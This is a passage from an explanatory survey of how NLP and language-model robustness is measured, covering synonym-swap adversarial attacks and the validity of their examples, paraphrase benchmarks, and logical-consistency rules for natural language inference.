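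In the other direction, making true stories look invented, plain paraphrases succeeded at the first attempt only 0.8% of the time and attacks 0.0%. Llama 3.3 added sensory detail and cut words about thinking regardless of the intended direction, and both changes make a text look true. The volunteers, by contrast, added detail to invented stories and removed it from true ones. However, Llama 3.3 had no examples or training for the task. A paraphraser rewarded for success, like the one in Hallucination-R1, might have learned to make true stories look invented.

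## How often does a rewording keep the meaning and still change the answer?

Rewording the stories in Pfründer and colleagues' study could not change the correct label, but in most tasks it can. An attack's success rate therefore includes both rewordings that the model got wrong and rewordings that changed the correct answer. If an attack changes the model's answer on 80% of inputs, and 60% of those rewordings keep the meaning, the rate of valid failures is 0.8 × 0.6, or 48%.

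### An audit of two synonym attacks

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, checked TextFooler and GeneticAttack, two attacks that replace words with synonyms. GeneticAttack keeps a pool of altered texts and repeatedly recombines the most damaging ones. Both attacks are meant to preserve meaning and grammar and to go unnoticed by readers.

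The audit sorts such aims into four kinds of constraint and uses a line of Shakespeare to show how a text can break each one.

| Constraint | A version of "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" that breaks it |
|---|---|
| Meaning | "Shall I compare thee to a winter's day?" |
| Grammar | "Shall I compares thee to a summer's day?" |
| Overlap (few characters changed) | the same line with many misspellings |
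| Non-suspicion | "Am I gonna compare thee to a summer's day?" |

Which constraints matter depends on the purpose. Someone trying to get a copied essay past a plagiarism checker needs good grammar, while a developer looking for faults may not. A rewording that keeps the meaning can still change the correct answer. For example, replacing "why" with "wherefore" does so if the task is to tell modern English from Shakespeare's.

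Morris and colleagues asked people whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and set 4 as the pass mark. They avoided asking how "similar" the texts were, since people may call two sentences similar just because only a few words differ. TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70. In one example, TextFooler changed the description of a film from a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". BERT changed its label from positive to negative, which is arguably correct for the new text.

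A grammar checker found 39% more errors in the altered texts than in the originals. Some were errors that people almost never make, such as "don't really want to knew". The checker flagged this kind of error 123 times in the altered texts and twice in the originals. Judges shown a mixture of real film reviews and TextFooler's versions told them apart 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

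These ratings measure whether the meaning stayed the same. Jin and colleagues instead checked whether the label did, and got a much better result, with people giving 92% of TextFooler's short film reviews the same label as the original. "Gargantuan character interaction" no longer means "Great character interaction", but a reader may still take it as praise. If an example is valid whenever its stated answer is still correct, a meaning score of 3.28 understates how many of the film reviews are valid.

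### What happens when the constraints get stricter

Morris and colleagues then kept TextFooler's search but tightened its filters. They raised the minimum cosine similarity to 0.9 for swapped words and 0.98 for whole sentences, using human ratings to help choose these thresholds. They also rejected any swap that introduced a grammar error. The success rates below count only texts that BERT classified correctly before the attack.

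| Data set | Meaning rating, before → after | Attack success, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, full length (IMDB) | 3.41 → 4.06 | 85.0% → 13.9% |
| Business reviews (Yelp) | 3.05 → 3.94 | 93.2% → 5.3% |
| Film reviews, single sentences (MR) | 3.37 → 4.18 | 86.6% → 10.6% |
| Inference (SNLI) | not rated | 94.5% → 7.2% |
| Inference (MNLI) | not rated | 95.1% → 14.8% |

The success rate fell by 71 to 88 percentage points, mostly because of the stricter limit on swapped words. When Morris and colleagues removed only that limit, the success rate rose to between 53% and 87%, whereas removing only the grammar check raised it by less than two points.

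More than a tenth of TextFooler's successes may have been valid, because requiring a sentence similarity of 0.98 also rejects many good paraphrases, and a search with fewer permitted swaps may miss a valid rewording that would have changed the model's answer. For BERT on single-sentence reviews, the true rate of valid failures under synonym swaps is probably between 10.6% and 86.6%.

The strictness of the filters can also change which attack looks best. Jin and colleagues reported a higher success rate for TextFooler than GeneticAttack's creators had for their attack, but that apparent lead came about because TextFooler accepted worse synonyms. With the same filters on both, GeneticAttack succeeds more often, 95.0% to 91.1% with loose filters and 12.0% to 10.6% with strict ones, although it needs over 40 times as many queries.

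### How automatic similarity checks work

An attack may consider hundreds of candidate rewordings for one input, too many for people to check. Attacks usually rely instead on a similarity score with a cut-off, as TextFooler and Ribeiro and colleagues' method do.

Some scores, such as BLEU from machine translation, are based on how many words and short runs of words two texts share. Changing a single word can reverse a sentence's meaning but barely affect such a score. Swapping two names can also change the meaning while keeping exactly the same words, as in "The museum moved from Oslo to Bergen" and "The museum moved from Bergen to Oslo".

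Other scores compare the vectors from a sentence encoder, as TextFooler does, so texts with no words in common can still count as close.

Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2020), in *Elephant in the Room*, compared both kinds of score with human judgment. They attacked classifiers of short Yelp reviews and tuned each attack to lower accuracy by roughly the same amount, because a stronger attack usually needs cruder edits. Crowdworkers judged 50 examples per attack. The table compares TextFooler with a version of HotFlip that swaps whole words, at settings that lowered the classifier's accuracy from 96.8% to about 75%. Both scores are out of 100.

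| | Word overlap (BLEU) | Encoder similarity | People said it was not a good paraphrase | People saw the opposite sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip | 80.0 | 38.1 | 81% | 27% |
| TextFooler | 88.5 | 84.1 | 19% | 21% |

People found one attack's paraphrases far worse than the other's, but the two attacks score almost the same on word overlap. The encoder does separate them. Even so, readers judged about a fifth of TextFooler's examples to have the opposite sentiment, although the encoder gave those examples a high score. On unaltered reviews, readers disagreed with the label only 6% of the time. Xu and colleagues conclude that the attacks partly "cheat" by reversing the sentiment and then counting the classifier's new answer as an error. They argue that only people can check whether a label still holds.

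They also had trouble automating a fluency check. A BERT model trained to classify sentences as acceptable or unacceptable English rated incoherent strings of words as very acceptable, so they switched to a score based on the probability a language model assigns to the sentence.

### Attacking the similarity check itself

A sentence encoder is a neural network, so it has adversarial examples of its own. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (Morris, 2020) searches for them by reversing the goal of an ordinary word-swapping attack. It replaces words with antonyms from WordNet and looks for versions that the encoder still scores as similar to the original.

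One of the resulting pairs is "Two men are sitting down" and "Two women are standing down". These were hypotheses in a natural language inference (NLI) task whose premise described two bearded men sitting side by side. The NLI model correctly changed its answer from entailment to contradiction. The encoder mistakenly rated the two versions as similar, so an attack that relied on it would have recorded the NLI model's correct answer as a failure.

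In the main experiment, Morris required at least three words to be replaced with antonyms. One review said that a film "may please those who love movies" with loud pop songs, but would disgust young science fiction fans. The altered version said that it "may displease those who hate" such films and would disgust old fans.

To compare similarity checks, Morris varied the threshold and measured how often two attacks succeeded at each setting. One swapped in synonyms to fool a classifier, and the other swapped in antonyms to fool the check. As the threshold is loosened, a useful check lets through many of the successful synonym swaps before it lets through antonyms. The score is the area under the curve of one success rate plotted against the other, divided by the largest possible area. If synonym attacks succeed at most 70% of the time and antonym attacks at most 30%, the largest possible area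 is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, so a curve with an area of 0.105 scores 0.5. A check that lets through all the antonyms at a single threshold scores 0.

The Universal Sentence Encoder, which TextFooler uses, scored between 0.38 and 0.73 on nine combinations of classifier and data set. BERTScore, which compares texts word by word using BERT's vectors, scored lower on all nine, between 0.29 and 0.59, even though it matches human judgments of translation quality more closely. A check can do well on ordinary sentences and still fail on sentences that a search selected to exploit it.

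Morris's synonym search succeeded more than twice as often as the antonym search at any threshold, and Morris takes this as a sign that most published adversarial examples may be real errors by the target model. The comparison supports that only weakly, because the two searches look for different things, and the share of invalid examples among the synonym successes could be higher or lower than the comparison suggests. Morris also cites human studies in which such examples kept their meaning "around 65% of the time". That figure looks like TextFooler's average rating of 3.28 divided by the maximum of 5, which would make it a middling score, not a share of examples.

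A fixed similarity threshold is stricter for short texts, because one changed word moves the vector of an eight-word sentence much more than that of a 200-word review. TextFooler therefore compares only the 15 words around each swap.

### Rewording whole benchmarks

An attack searches for the worst wording, so its success rate doesn't say how a model copes with the ordinary variety of ways in which people ask things. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, reworded questions from four benchmarks without trying to mislead anyone. Two contain factual questions (SimpleQA and TruthfulQA) and two contain maths problems (GSM8K and MATH-500). They made the rewordings in four steps:

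1. GPT-4.1-mini writes several paraphrases of each question.
2. A filter drops any that share 80% or more of their words with the original.
3. GPT-4.1-mini checks that each remaining paraphrase asks for the same information.
4. An NLI model checks that the original and the paraphrase entail each other.

People then compared about 1,250 of the pairs and agreed that they asked the same thing in 92–98% of cases, depending on the benchmark.

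Faghih and colleagues tested 13 models, and GPT-4.1 was among the strongest. The models always output the most probable next token, so the same wording should produce the same answer each time.

| Original wording → average over all wordings | SimpleQA | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 9.1% → 7.1% | 52.3% → 51.0% | 80.6% → 77.3% | 44.8% → 43.3% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 4.2% → 4.0% | 65.2% → 61.3% | 94.2% → 88.9% | 92.5% → 87.7% |
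| GPT-4.1 | 38.3% → 37.4% | 76.3% → 73.7% | 94.0% → 89.7% | 94.4% → 90.5% |

Rewording usually changed accuracy by no more than about five points, but results on individual questions were much less stable. On TruthfulQA, using GPT-3.5-Turbo's most common result across the wordings of each question changed its accuracy by only half a point. But that result differed from the one for the original wording on 16.5% of questions, and 30.8% of questions produced at least two different results. Accuracy can stay nearly the same despite these changes because questions that go from wrong to right offset those that go from right to wrong.

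The highest rates in the study are 23% for a changed result and 47% for at least two different results. Some of these changes are between a wrong answer and no answer, because answers to the factual questions can be correct, incorrect or "not attempted". GPT-3.5-Turbo's result on SimpleQA changed for 21.8% of questions, but it was right on only 9.1% in the original wording and 6.8% by majority. Even if those two groups had no questions in common, only 15.9% of questions could have changed to or from correct. So at least a quarter of the changes were between a wrong answer and no answer.

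Some of the fall in average accuracy may also come from bad paraphrases. On GSM8K, all 13 models lost between 3.3 and 6.4 points, whether they started at 63% or at 95%. If people rejected between 2% and 8% of the paraphrases, even a perfectly stable model would lose about this much. The majority-vote results fit that explanation, because an occasional bad paraphrase can't outvote several good ones. GPT-4.1's majority-vote accuracy on GSM8K was 93.6%, close to its original 94.0%. But Faghih and colleagues say that a stricter check by several judges left their conclusions unchanged, and a few bad paraphrases couldn't produce the large per-question changes on TruthfulQA.

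Answers to multiple-choice questions are similarly unstable. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) describes a study that gave models each question in its original form and in five paraphrases, and counted how many of the four options each model chose across the six versions. Most models, including the leading ones, changed their choice on some questions. Several very consistent models were inaccurate, which is possible because a model that always chose the first option would be perfectly consistent. According to Faghih and colleagues, the paraphrases lowered the scores but mostly left the ranking of the models intact. *RoParQ* (2025), which paraphrases questions from MMLU and three other sets, found that larger models are usually more consistent, though gaps remain.

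People also change their answers when a question is reworded. On questions about values, *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) reports about 85% agreement across paraphrases for people, about 90% for one of the nine models tested and 100% for the other eight. These questions have no correct answers, so the figures don't measure factual errors, but they show that models don't always react to wording more than people do.

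### Changing one word in a maths problem

*MSCR* (2025) reports far larger effects from an attack that changes a single word in a maths problem. For each word, the attack collects possible replacements from the nearest words in the target model's vectors, WordNet's synonyms, and BERT's predictions when the word is hidden. It tries them one at a time until the target model gives a wrong answer. A second model, Qwen3-Max, must then confirm that the answer is wrong.

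| Model | GSM8K, before → after | MATH500, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 85.9% → 36.0% | 76.2% → 49.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 93.9% → 65.4% | 57.6% → 45.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 94.4% → 75.6% | 93.0% → 79.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 98.1% → 77.8% | 92.0% → 75.0% |

As with CatAttack, chance errors build up over many tries, so these numbers are larger than the effect of wording alone. The attack can try dozens of versions of a problem, and the models chose their words with some randomness (a temperature of 0.6). With 50 tries per problem, even a 0.5% chance of error on each try would produce at least one failure on about 22% of problems, which is close to Gemma's drop in accuracy on GSM8K. Gemma's average error rate on the original problems was 1.9%, though most of those errors probably fall on a few hard problems. *MSCR* doesn't report a test that gives the original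 problems the same number of tries.

Several of its examples look more like retries than rewordings. In one, the only change is a lowercase "c" in "Carla", and in another the altered problem has the same words as the original.

Other examples are invalid. In one problem, Josh buys a house for \$80,000, spends \$50,000 on repairs, and increases its value by 150%. The house is then worth \$200,000, so his profit is \$70,000. The attack changed "by 150%" to "to 150%", which on the plainest reading makes the house worth \$120,000 and leaves Josh with a loss. Gemma answered \$65,000, and the attack counted that as wrong because it didn't match the original answer of \$70,000. Another replacement changed "less than" to "less Ethan". *MSCR* has no human check, so nobody knows how common such cases are.

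Random slips can't be the whole explanation, however, because one model's slips shouldn't recur in another. When OpenAI's o3 attempted the problems built against Gemma, its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 97.4% to 81.5%, nearly as large a drop as Gemma's. Either both models share a weakness, or many of the swaps changed the correct answer. The second seems more likely because o3 is so strong at primary-school arithmetic, but people would have to read the problems to be sure.

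### Telling rewording apart from chance

Measuring how much variation a new wording adds requires repeated runs of the same wording. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 90% of the time, whatever the wording. If it answers two wordings once each, one answer will be right and the other wrong in 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of cases. Asking the same question twice would also give 18%, so these differences are not evidence of sensitivity to wording. Faghih and colleagues avoid the problem by removing the randomness, but their results therefore can't show whether a user with ordinary settings would see more variation from rephrasing a question than from repeating it.

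*Humanity's First Exam* does include repeats, and it covers the models of late 2026. Its 544 questions, some with pictures, form 136 families of four. Each family has one original and three close variants, with changes such as new names, reordered clauses or a different picture layout. Every model answered every question six times. The main score estimates how often a model would get all four questions in a family right on four tries each, or 16 correct answers in a row. For one question with $c$ correct answers out of six, the chance that four randomly chosen answers are all correct is

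$$\binom{c}{4} \Big/ \binom{6}{4},$$

and the family's score is the product for its four questions. One wrong answer in six already lowers a question's score to 5/15, or a third.

| Model | One try | Same question right four times | Expected for four unrelated questions | All four variants right four times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 90.4% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 84.2% | 86.9% |
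| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 83.5% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 77.4% | 80.5% |

The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try and averaged about 86% on the strict score. Repeating a question lowers their scores by only 0.3 to 1.9 points. Adding the variants lowers them much more, but mainly because any test that demands 16 correct answers in a row turns a small error rate into a large one, not because the models are sensitive to wording. The fourth column, which raises the third to the fourth power, shows that four unrelated questions with the same error rate would give nearly the same result.

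Among the twelve best models, 61% to 85% of the families with any error had errors on only one of the four variants, whereas a model that lacked the skill should fail all four. Different models also tend to fail the same variant. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. Of the 108 answers to that variant, 78 were wrong, compared with 11 wrong answers across the other three combined. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall on the strict score came from questions that a model got wrong all six times, and half from questions it sometimes got right.

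So some errors are due to the particular version of a question rather than chance. But the variants aren't pure paraphrases, since the correct answer may differ between them and a new picture can be harder to see. About 73% of the wrong answers were visual perception errors. The nine best models scored 83% to 97% on the strict measure for families without pictures, and 64% to 89% for those with pictures.

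The exam also overstates how often models fail easy questions in general, because a question was included only if at least one of several earlier models had failed it. People would also do badly under the same rule. Individuals answered 90.8% of the originals in the final set correctly, less than the best models score on one try. If their errors were independent, they would get 16 in a row right only about 21% of the time.

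### Whether strict grading is to blame

Some of the sensitivity that these studies report could come from exact-match grading. Rewording a question often changes the form of the answer, for example from "1952" to "in 1952", and exact match would count those as different answers.

The objection has most force for tests like SQuAD, where the answer has to match a string. It explains much less of the recent results. Faghih and colleagues grade factual answers against a rubric and treat 0.25 and 1/4 as the same number, and single questions still changed. In *Humanity's First Exam*, a language model compares the meaning of each reply with the reference answer. When Claude Fable 5.2 reviewed the replies marked wrong, it found only 3% of them possibly correct. The five best models got about 3% of replies wrong, so a 3% rate of grading errors would affect about one reply in a thousand. Over 16 replies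 that could spoil at most 1.5% of families, and the shortfall is 14%. (The rate may be higher for the best models, which make fewer real errors for the grading errors to hide among.)

Scoring rules can still matter for particular models. The exam counts a refusal as a failure, and Claude Opus 5.5 would have scored 67.4% instead of 63.0% without its refusals.

Lenient grading also doesn't help when a paraphrase changes the correct answer. In the problem about Josh's house, the paraphrase changed the answer, but the attack still compared Gemma's response with the original key, and a second model confirmed the verdict.

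## How can logical rules expose errors without labelled answers?

A logical rule can expose a mistake without an answer key. A survey, *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025), describes a model called Macaw that answered yes to "Is a sparrow a bird?" and "Does a bird have feet?" but no to "Does a sparrow have feet?" The first two answers imply that a sparrow has feet, so at least one of the three answers is wrong, but the rule doesn't show which.

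### Five rules for natural language inference

Minervini and Riedel (2018) applied this idea to NLI in *Adversarially Regularising Neural NLI Models to Integrate Logical Background Knowledge*. In the table, ent, con and neu stand for the labels entailment, contradiction and neutral, so ent(a, b) means that sentence a entails sentence b.

| Rule | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every sentence entails itself. | $\top \Rightarrow \mathrm{ent}(a,a)$ |
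| 2 | If a contradicts b, then b contradicts a. | $\mathrm{con}(a,b) \Rightarrow \mathrm{con}(b,a)$ |
| 3 | If a entails b, then b doesn't contradict a. | $\mathrm{ent}(a,b) \Rightarrow \neg\,\mathrm{con}(b,a)$ |
| 4 | If a is neutral towards b, then b doesn't contradict a. | $\mathrm{neu}(a,b) \Rightarrow \neg\,\mathrm{con}(b,a)$ |
| 5 | If a entails b and b entails c, then a entails c. | $\mathrm{ent}(a,b) \wedge \mathrm{ent}(b,c) \Rightarrow \mathrm{ent}(a,c)$ |

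The symbol $\top$ means "always true", $\neg$ means "not" and $\wedge$ means "and". Rules 3 and 4 together only restate rule 2, because a pair that isn't a contradiction must be an entailment or neutral. Listing them separately helps with counting, since each rule covers pairs with a different label.

A model's final labels show whether it has broken a rule, but not how close it is to breaking one. Minervini and Riedel therefore use the model's probabilities. They call the part of a rule before the arrow the body and the part after it the head, and define the inconsistency loss as

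$$\mathcal{J} = \max\big(0,\; p(\text{body}) - p(\text{head})\big).$$

Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.9 that a contradicts b, but only 0.2 that b contradicts a. The loss for rule 2 is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. If the second probability were 0.95, the loss would be zero, because the head only has to be at least as probable as the body.

The body of rule 5 has two parts, and its probability is the lower of the two parts' probabilities. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.95 that "The girl plays with a red ball" entails "The girl plays with a ball", and 0.8 that the second sentence entails "The girl plays". The body then has a probability of 0.8. If the model gives only 0.3 that the sentence about the red ball entails "The girl plays", the loss is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5.

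### Searching for sentences that break a rule

The search needs the model's probabilities but no labels:

1. Take real sentences from the training data, or sample some from a language model.
2. Make small variations by changing a word, deleting a parse subtree (a grammatical unit such as "in the water") or inserting a subtree from another sentence.
3. Discard implausible variations, using a language model's perplexity, which is low for text the model finds easy to predict.
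4. Keep the variation with the highest inconsistency loss.

The aim is to find the set of sentences $S$ that maximises $\mathcal{J}(S)$ while keeping its perplexity below a limit. (The printed formula instead puts an upper limit on log-probability, which would keep the least plausible sentences, but the text makes the intention clear.)

In one case, the search started with a sentence about a boy drinking from a water fountain and two copies of "A male is getting a drink of water". It changed "male" to "man" in one copy. The target model, a small neural network called DAM, predicted that the boy sentence entailed the "male" sentence and that the "male" sentence entailed the "man" sentence, but that the boy sentence didn't entail the "man" sentence. The loss rose from zero to over 0.9. A reader can see that the second prediction is wrong, because a male may be a boy. The third prediction was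 correct, although rule 5 seems to forbid it.

Other generated sentences were stranger, such as "A dog is hosting an event". Minervini and Riedel didn't measure how many of them made sense. This omission matters less than it would for paraphrases, because the rules should hold for any meaningful sentences, however odd. But a garbled sentence has no correct label, so inconsistent answers about it are weak evidence of a model error.

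### How often the models broke the rules

Minervini and Riedel also gave three models unaltered sentence pairs from SNLI's training set, each in both orders, and counted the violations. The rates for rules 2 to 4 cover only pairs that the model had given the label in the rule's body. The last column combines the violation counts for those three rules to give the share of all pairs that the model treated as a contradiction in only one order.

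| Model | SNLI test accuracy | Rule 1 broken | Rule 2 broken | Rule 3 broken | Rule 4 broken | One-way contradictions, all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cBiLSTM | 81.0% | 23.76% | 46.17% | 12.29% | 18.91% | 25.2% |
| DAM | 86.3% | 0.09% | 16.70% | 5.92% | 16.32% | 12.7% |
| ESIM | 87.3% | 1.00% | 9.84% | 3.23% | 10.08% | 7.5% |

The cBiLSTM model failed to predict that a sentence entails itself almost a quarter of the time. Even ESIM changed its label for about a tenth of the pairs it had classified as contradictions when the two sentences were swapped. Minervini and Riedel give no rate for rule 5.

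The models had trained on these pairs, but in only one order. According to Bowman and colleagues, SNLI's first sentences average 14.1 words and its second sentences 8.3. Reversing a pair therefore puts a long sentence where the model had mostly seen short ones, which may explain some of the violations. They are still errors, because sentence length has no bearing on whether two statements conflict.

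Besides consistency, Minervini and Riedel measured accuracy, which requires labels. They built their test sets from existing SNLI test pairs rather than sentences produced by the search. For each model, they selected the 100, 500 or 1,000 pairs with the highest loss on rules 1 to 4, included each pair in both orders, and labelled the reversed pairs by hand.

On the 100-pair sets selected against them, the models scored between 47% and 52%. The selection nearly guarantees scores this low, because a model that predicts a contradiction in only one order can get at most one of the two answers right, so it can't score above 50% on such pairs.

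Results on sets selected against other models are more informative. The pairs selected against ESIM, the most accurate model, lowered DAM to 55.7% and cBiLSTM to 47.9%. The pairs selected against cBiLSTM caused much less trouble, with DAM scoring 81.5% and ESIM 87.0%. The weakest model's violations were mostly its own, while the others shared many of ESIM's. (The same loss can also serve as a penalty during training.)

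### When the annotators break the rules

Whether two sentences contradict each other can depend on an unstated assumption. Bowman and colleagues give the example of one sentence reporting that a boat sank in the Pacific and another reporting that a boat sank in the Atlantic. The sentences contradict each other if they describe the same event, but the pair is neutral if they may describe different boats.

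SNLI's crowdworkers wrote their sentences as captions for the same photo, so paired sentences can usually be read as describing the same event. This assumption produces some odd contradictions. Bowman and colleagues note that, if it is applied strictly, "Ruth Bader Ginsburg was appointed to the US Supreme Court" contradicts "I had a sandwich for lunch today".

If one sentence contradicts another, the second also contradicts the first, as long as annotators are consistent about whether to assume that both describe the same people and events. The annotators of SICK, the collection of simple sentences that Iyyer and colleagues also used, were not consistent. *Correcting Contradictions* (Kalouli, Real and de Paiva, 2017) found 611 one-way contradictions among SICK's 9,840 pairs, or 6.2%. One pair put "a fearful little boy" on a climbing wall in one sentence and on the ground in the other. Nobody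 had told the annotators whether to assume it was the same boy, and each annotator saw a pair in only one order. Kalouli and colleagues set aside some cases as bad sentences or plain mistakes, but attribute 520 of the 611 to flaws like this in how the collection was built.

A model that reproduced SICK's labels perfectly would therefore break rule 2 on 6.2% of pairs. Given that, ESIM's 7.5% violation rate on SNLI looks less alarming, although the two datasets differ too much to compare closely.

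Transitivity (Rule 5) has a similar problem. It holds for strict entailment but can fail when "entails" means "makes likely". Some NLI guidelines count a sentence as entailed if a typical reader would think it "most likely true". Under such guidelines, "Pip is a penguin" entails "Pip is a bird", and "Pip is a bird" might entail "Pip can fly", but "Pip is a penguin" doesn't entail "Pip can fly", because penguins can't fly.

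The same-event assumption also causes errors outside the test sets. Chen, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *On Reference (In-)Determinacy in Natural Language Inference*, collected 1,143 pairs of a claim and a Wikipedia sentence that was usually about something else. Only 66 pairs were real contradictions. A T5 model trained on SNLI found 94% of them, but only 8% of the pairs it called contradictions were real. Such a model could wrongly call two unrelated sentences contradictory in both orders and still obey rule 2.

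### Using logic to make the edit

Minervini and Riedel's rules treat each sentence as a whole. With natural logic, we can work out how changing the words within a sentence affects its meaning. For example, tennis balls are a kind of ball, so "She threw tennis balls" entails "She threw balls". Negation reverses the direction, so "She did not throw balls" entails "She did not throw tennis balls".

*NatLogAttack* (Zheng and Zhu, 2023) uses this to edit the hypothesis, the second sentence of an NLI pair. Unlike a pure consistency test, it starts from a labelled pair, but it derives the new label by logic instead of assuming that the old one still holds. Some edits preserve the label, and others are designed to flip it. Below, $H$ is the old hypothesis and $H^*$ is the new one.

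| Old label → new label | Required relationship | Example of an edit |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment → entailment | $H$ entails $H^*$ | "did not throw tennis balls" → "did not throw tennis balls on her cellphone" |
| Contradiction → contradiction | $H^*$ entails $H$ | "The man is asleep" → "The man is asleep on a bench" |
| Neutral → neutral | $H^*$ entails $H$ | "The man is a doctor" → "The man is a tired doctor" |
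| Entailment → contradiction | $H$ entails not-$H^*$ | "He lied" → "He did not lie" |
| Entailment → neutral | $H$ entails neither $H^*$ nor not-$H^*$ | "She's wearing a nice hat" → "She's wearing a nice straw hat" |
| Contradiction → entailment | not-$H^*$ entails $H$ | "nobody is working" → "It is not true that nobody is working" |

A parser marks whether each word sits in a normal context or a reversed one, as after "not". The method then picks suitable replacements from WordNet, such as a synonym or a more general word, and can also add or remove modifiers and negations. A language model keeps the 100 most fluent candidates, which the attack tries on the target model one at a time. If all fail, it starts another round from the candidate that left the model least confident in the right label, up to 500 attempts in total.

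The logic doesn't guarantee a neutral label, because the relationship between the original and new hypotheses doesn't determine the relationship between the premise and the new hypothesis. For example, the premise "A man is eating a red apple" entails the hypothesis "A man is eating an apple". Adding "red" to the hypothesis meets the table's condition for making it neutral, but the premise still entails the new hypothesis.

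Zheng and Zhu therefore had at least three crowdworkers check each example. They counted an example as a success only if it fooled the model and most of the crowdworkers agreed with its intended label. The attack starts only from pairs the model had classified correctly. The table gives results for label-preserving attacks on BERT, with the average number of queries per successful attack in brackets. MNLI is more varied than SNLI, and MED tests the kind of reasoning shown in the tennis ball example.

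| Attack | SNLI | MNLI | SICK | MED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 34.5% (58) | 37.3% (75) | 30.7% (50) | 47.3% (51) |
| NatLogAttack | 35.7% (43) | 39.7% (50) | 43.6% (40) | 56.9% (43) |

On SNLI, the advantage over swapping synonyms is just over one percentage point. TextFooler's own human-checked success rate of 34.5% may be more useful. Morris and colleagues had measured its success against BERT on SNLI at 94.5% with its usual filters, so if the two set-ups are comparable, a little over a third of its apparent successes were valid. In one invalid example, TextFooler changed "Betty lives in Germany" to "Betty dies in Germany", which doesn't follow from her living in Berlin.

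Label-flipping attacks needed far fewer queries than label-preserving ones. Turning SNLI contradictions into entailments took an average of one query per success against BERT, with a human-checked success rate of 33.4%. These failures show overstability, since the model keeps its old label when a small edit has reversed the meaning. Zheng and Zhu conclude that models are more vulnerable to label-flipping attacks. The query counts support this, but success rates were clearly higher only when the new label was neutral, at 56.8% for RoBERTa on SNLI, compared with 36.5% for label-preserving attacks.

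### Consistency tests on language models

Larger models rarely break the simplest rule, that a sentence entails itself. In *Math Natural Language Inference*, de Paiva, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 would label mathematical sentences as entailing themselves. The models were wrong on only 3 of 2,312 pairs. In one error, the output stated that the two sentences were identical but labelled them neutral because there was "no logical inference or contradiction between them". The models more often broke the rule that contradiction is symmetric. In 49 of 495 cases, or about 10%, they labelled a pair a contradiction in one order but not in the other. This is close to ESIM's rate on SNLI, though the text was much harder.

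Newer tests put the same question in several logical forms. For *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, Gu and Chen (2026) built 350 families, each with a base question and four rewrites, and ran models on them in April 2026. One rewrite is the double negation ("Is it NOT the case that the ground is NOT wet?"). Another is the contrapositive, which turns "If it is raining, the ground is wet" into "If the ground is not wet, it is not raining".

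| Model | Base question right | All five versions right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini, no reasoning | 98.9% | 60.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, high reasoning | 96.0% | 85.4% |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 98.9% | 86.6% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 92.9% | 86.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.1% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.9% | 89.4% |
| o4-mini | 98.6% | 96.9% |

Gu and Chen call the last column consistency, but it compares every answer with a label, so it measures how often a model gets all five questions right. If GPT-5.4-mini answered five independent questions with 98.9% accuracy on each, it would get all five right 94.6% of the time. Its actual score is far lower, at 60.3%, so the logical rewrites are harder for it. The same calculation for o4-mini gives 93.2%, and its actual score is higher, so the gap between its two columns is not evidence of inconsistency.

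High reasoning effort raised GPT-5.4's score from 50% to 94% on question families with stacked negations, but lowered it from 92% to 20% on those about "all" and "some". The model answered "Cannot be determined" to 119 of the 250 questions about "all" and "some", and each of those answers was wrong according to the answer key.

Gu and Chen blame excessive caution, but the rule behind the answer key may be partly at fault. In traditional logic, "all the guards are armed" implies that some guard is armed, but in modern logic it doesn't, because there may be no guards. If the affected questions include inferences like this, "Cannot be determined" is a defensible answer. Yes-or-no replies to negative questions are also ambiguous in English. "No" in reply to "Is the ground not wet?" could mean that it is wet or that it isn't.

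Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, don't ask questions at all. They take the probabilities a base model gives to the next word and check whether these fit a rule, such as "if a golden retriever is a dog, it is a mammal". A model could satisfy this rule by luck. There are four combinations of true and false for the two statements, and only "dog but not mammal" breaks it, so random answers satisfy it 75% of the time. Richardson and colleagues subtract the chance rate $p_0$ from the model's probability $p$ of satisfying the rule:

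$$\rho = \frac{p - p_0}{1 - p_0}.$$

A probability of 0.8 sounds good, but here it gives only (0.8 − 0.75)/0.25 = 0.2.

One study tested 12 models with up to 14 billion parameters. The models beat chance in only 16–23% of examples on the rule that a statement and its negation can't both be true or both be false. On transitivity, larger models often did worse. The smallest Gemma 3 model beat chance in 81.0% of examples, while the largest one tested did so in 40.4%.

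Richardson and colleagues warn that this doesn't mean larger models reason worse. People are more likely to write "A golden retriever is a dog" than "A golden retriever is a mammal", although both are true. A model that predicts ordinary writing well will give "dog" the higher probability, which counts against it under this rule. Richardson and colleagues adjust for the number of plausible next words, but this doesn't correct for the difference between what is true and what people usually write.

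### Consistent but wrong

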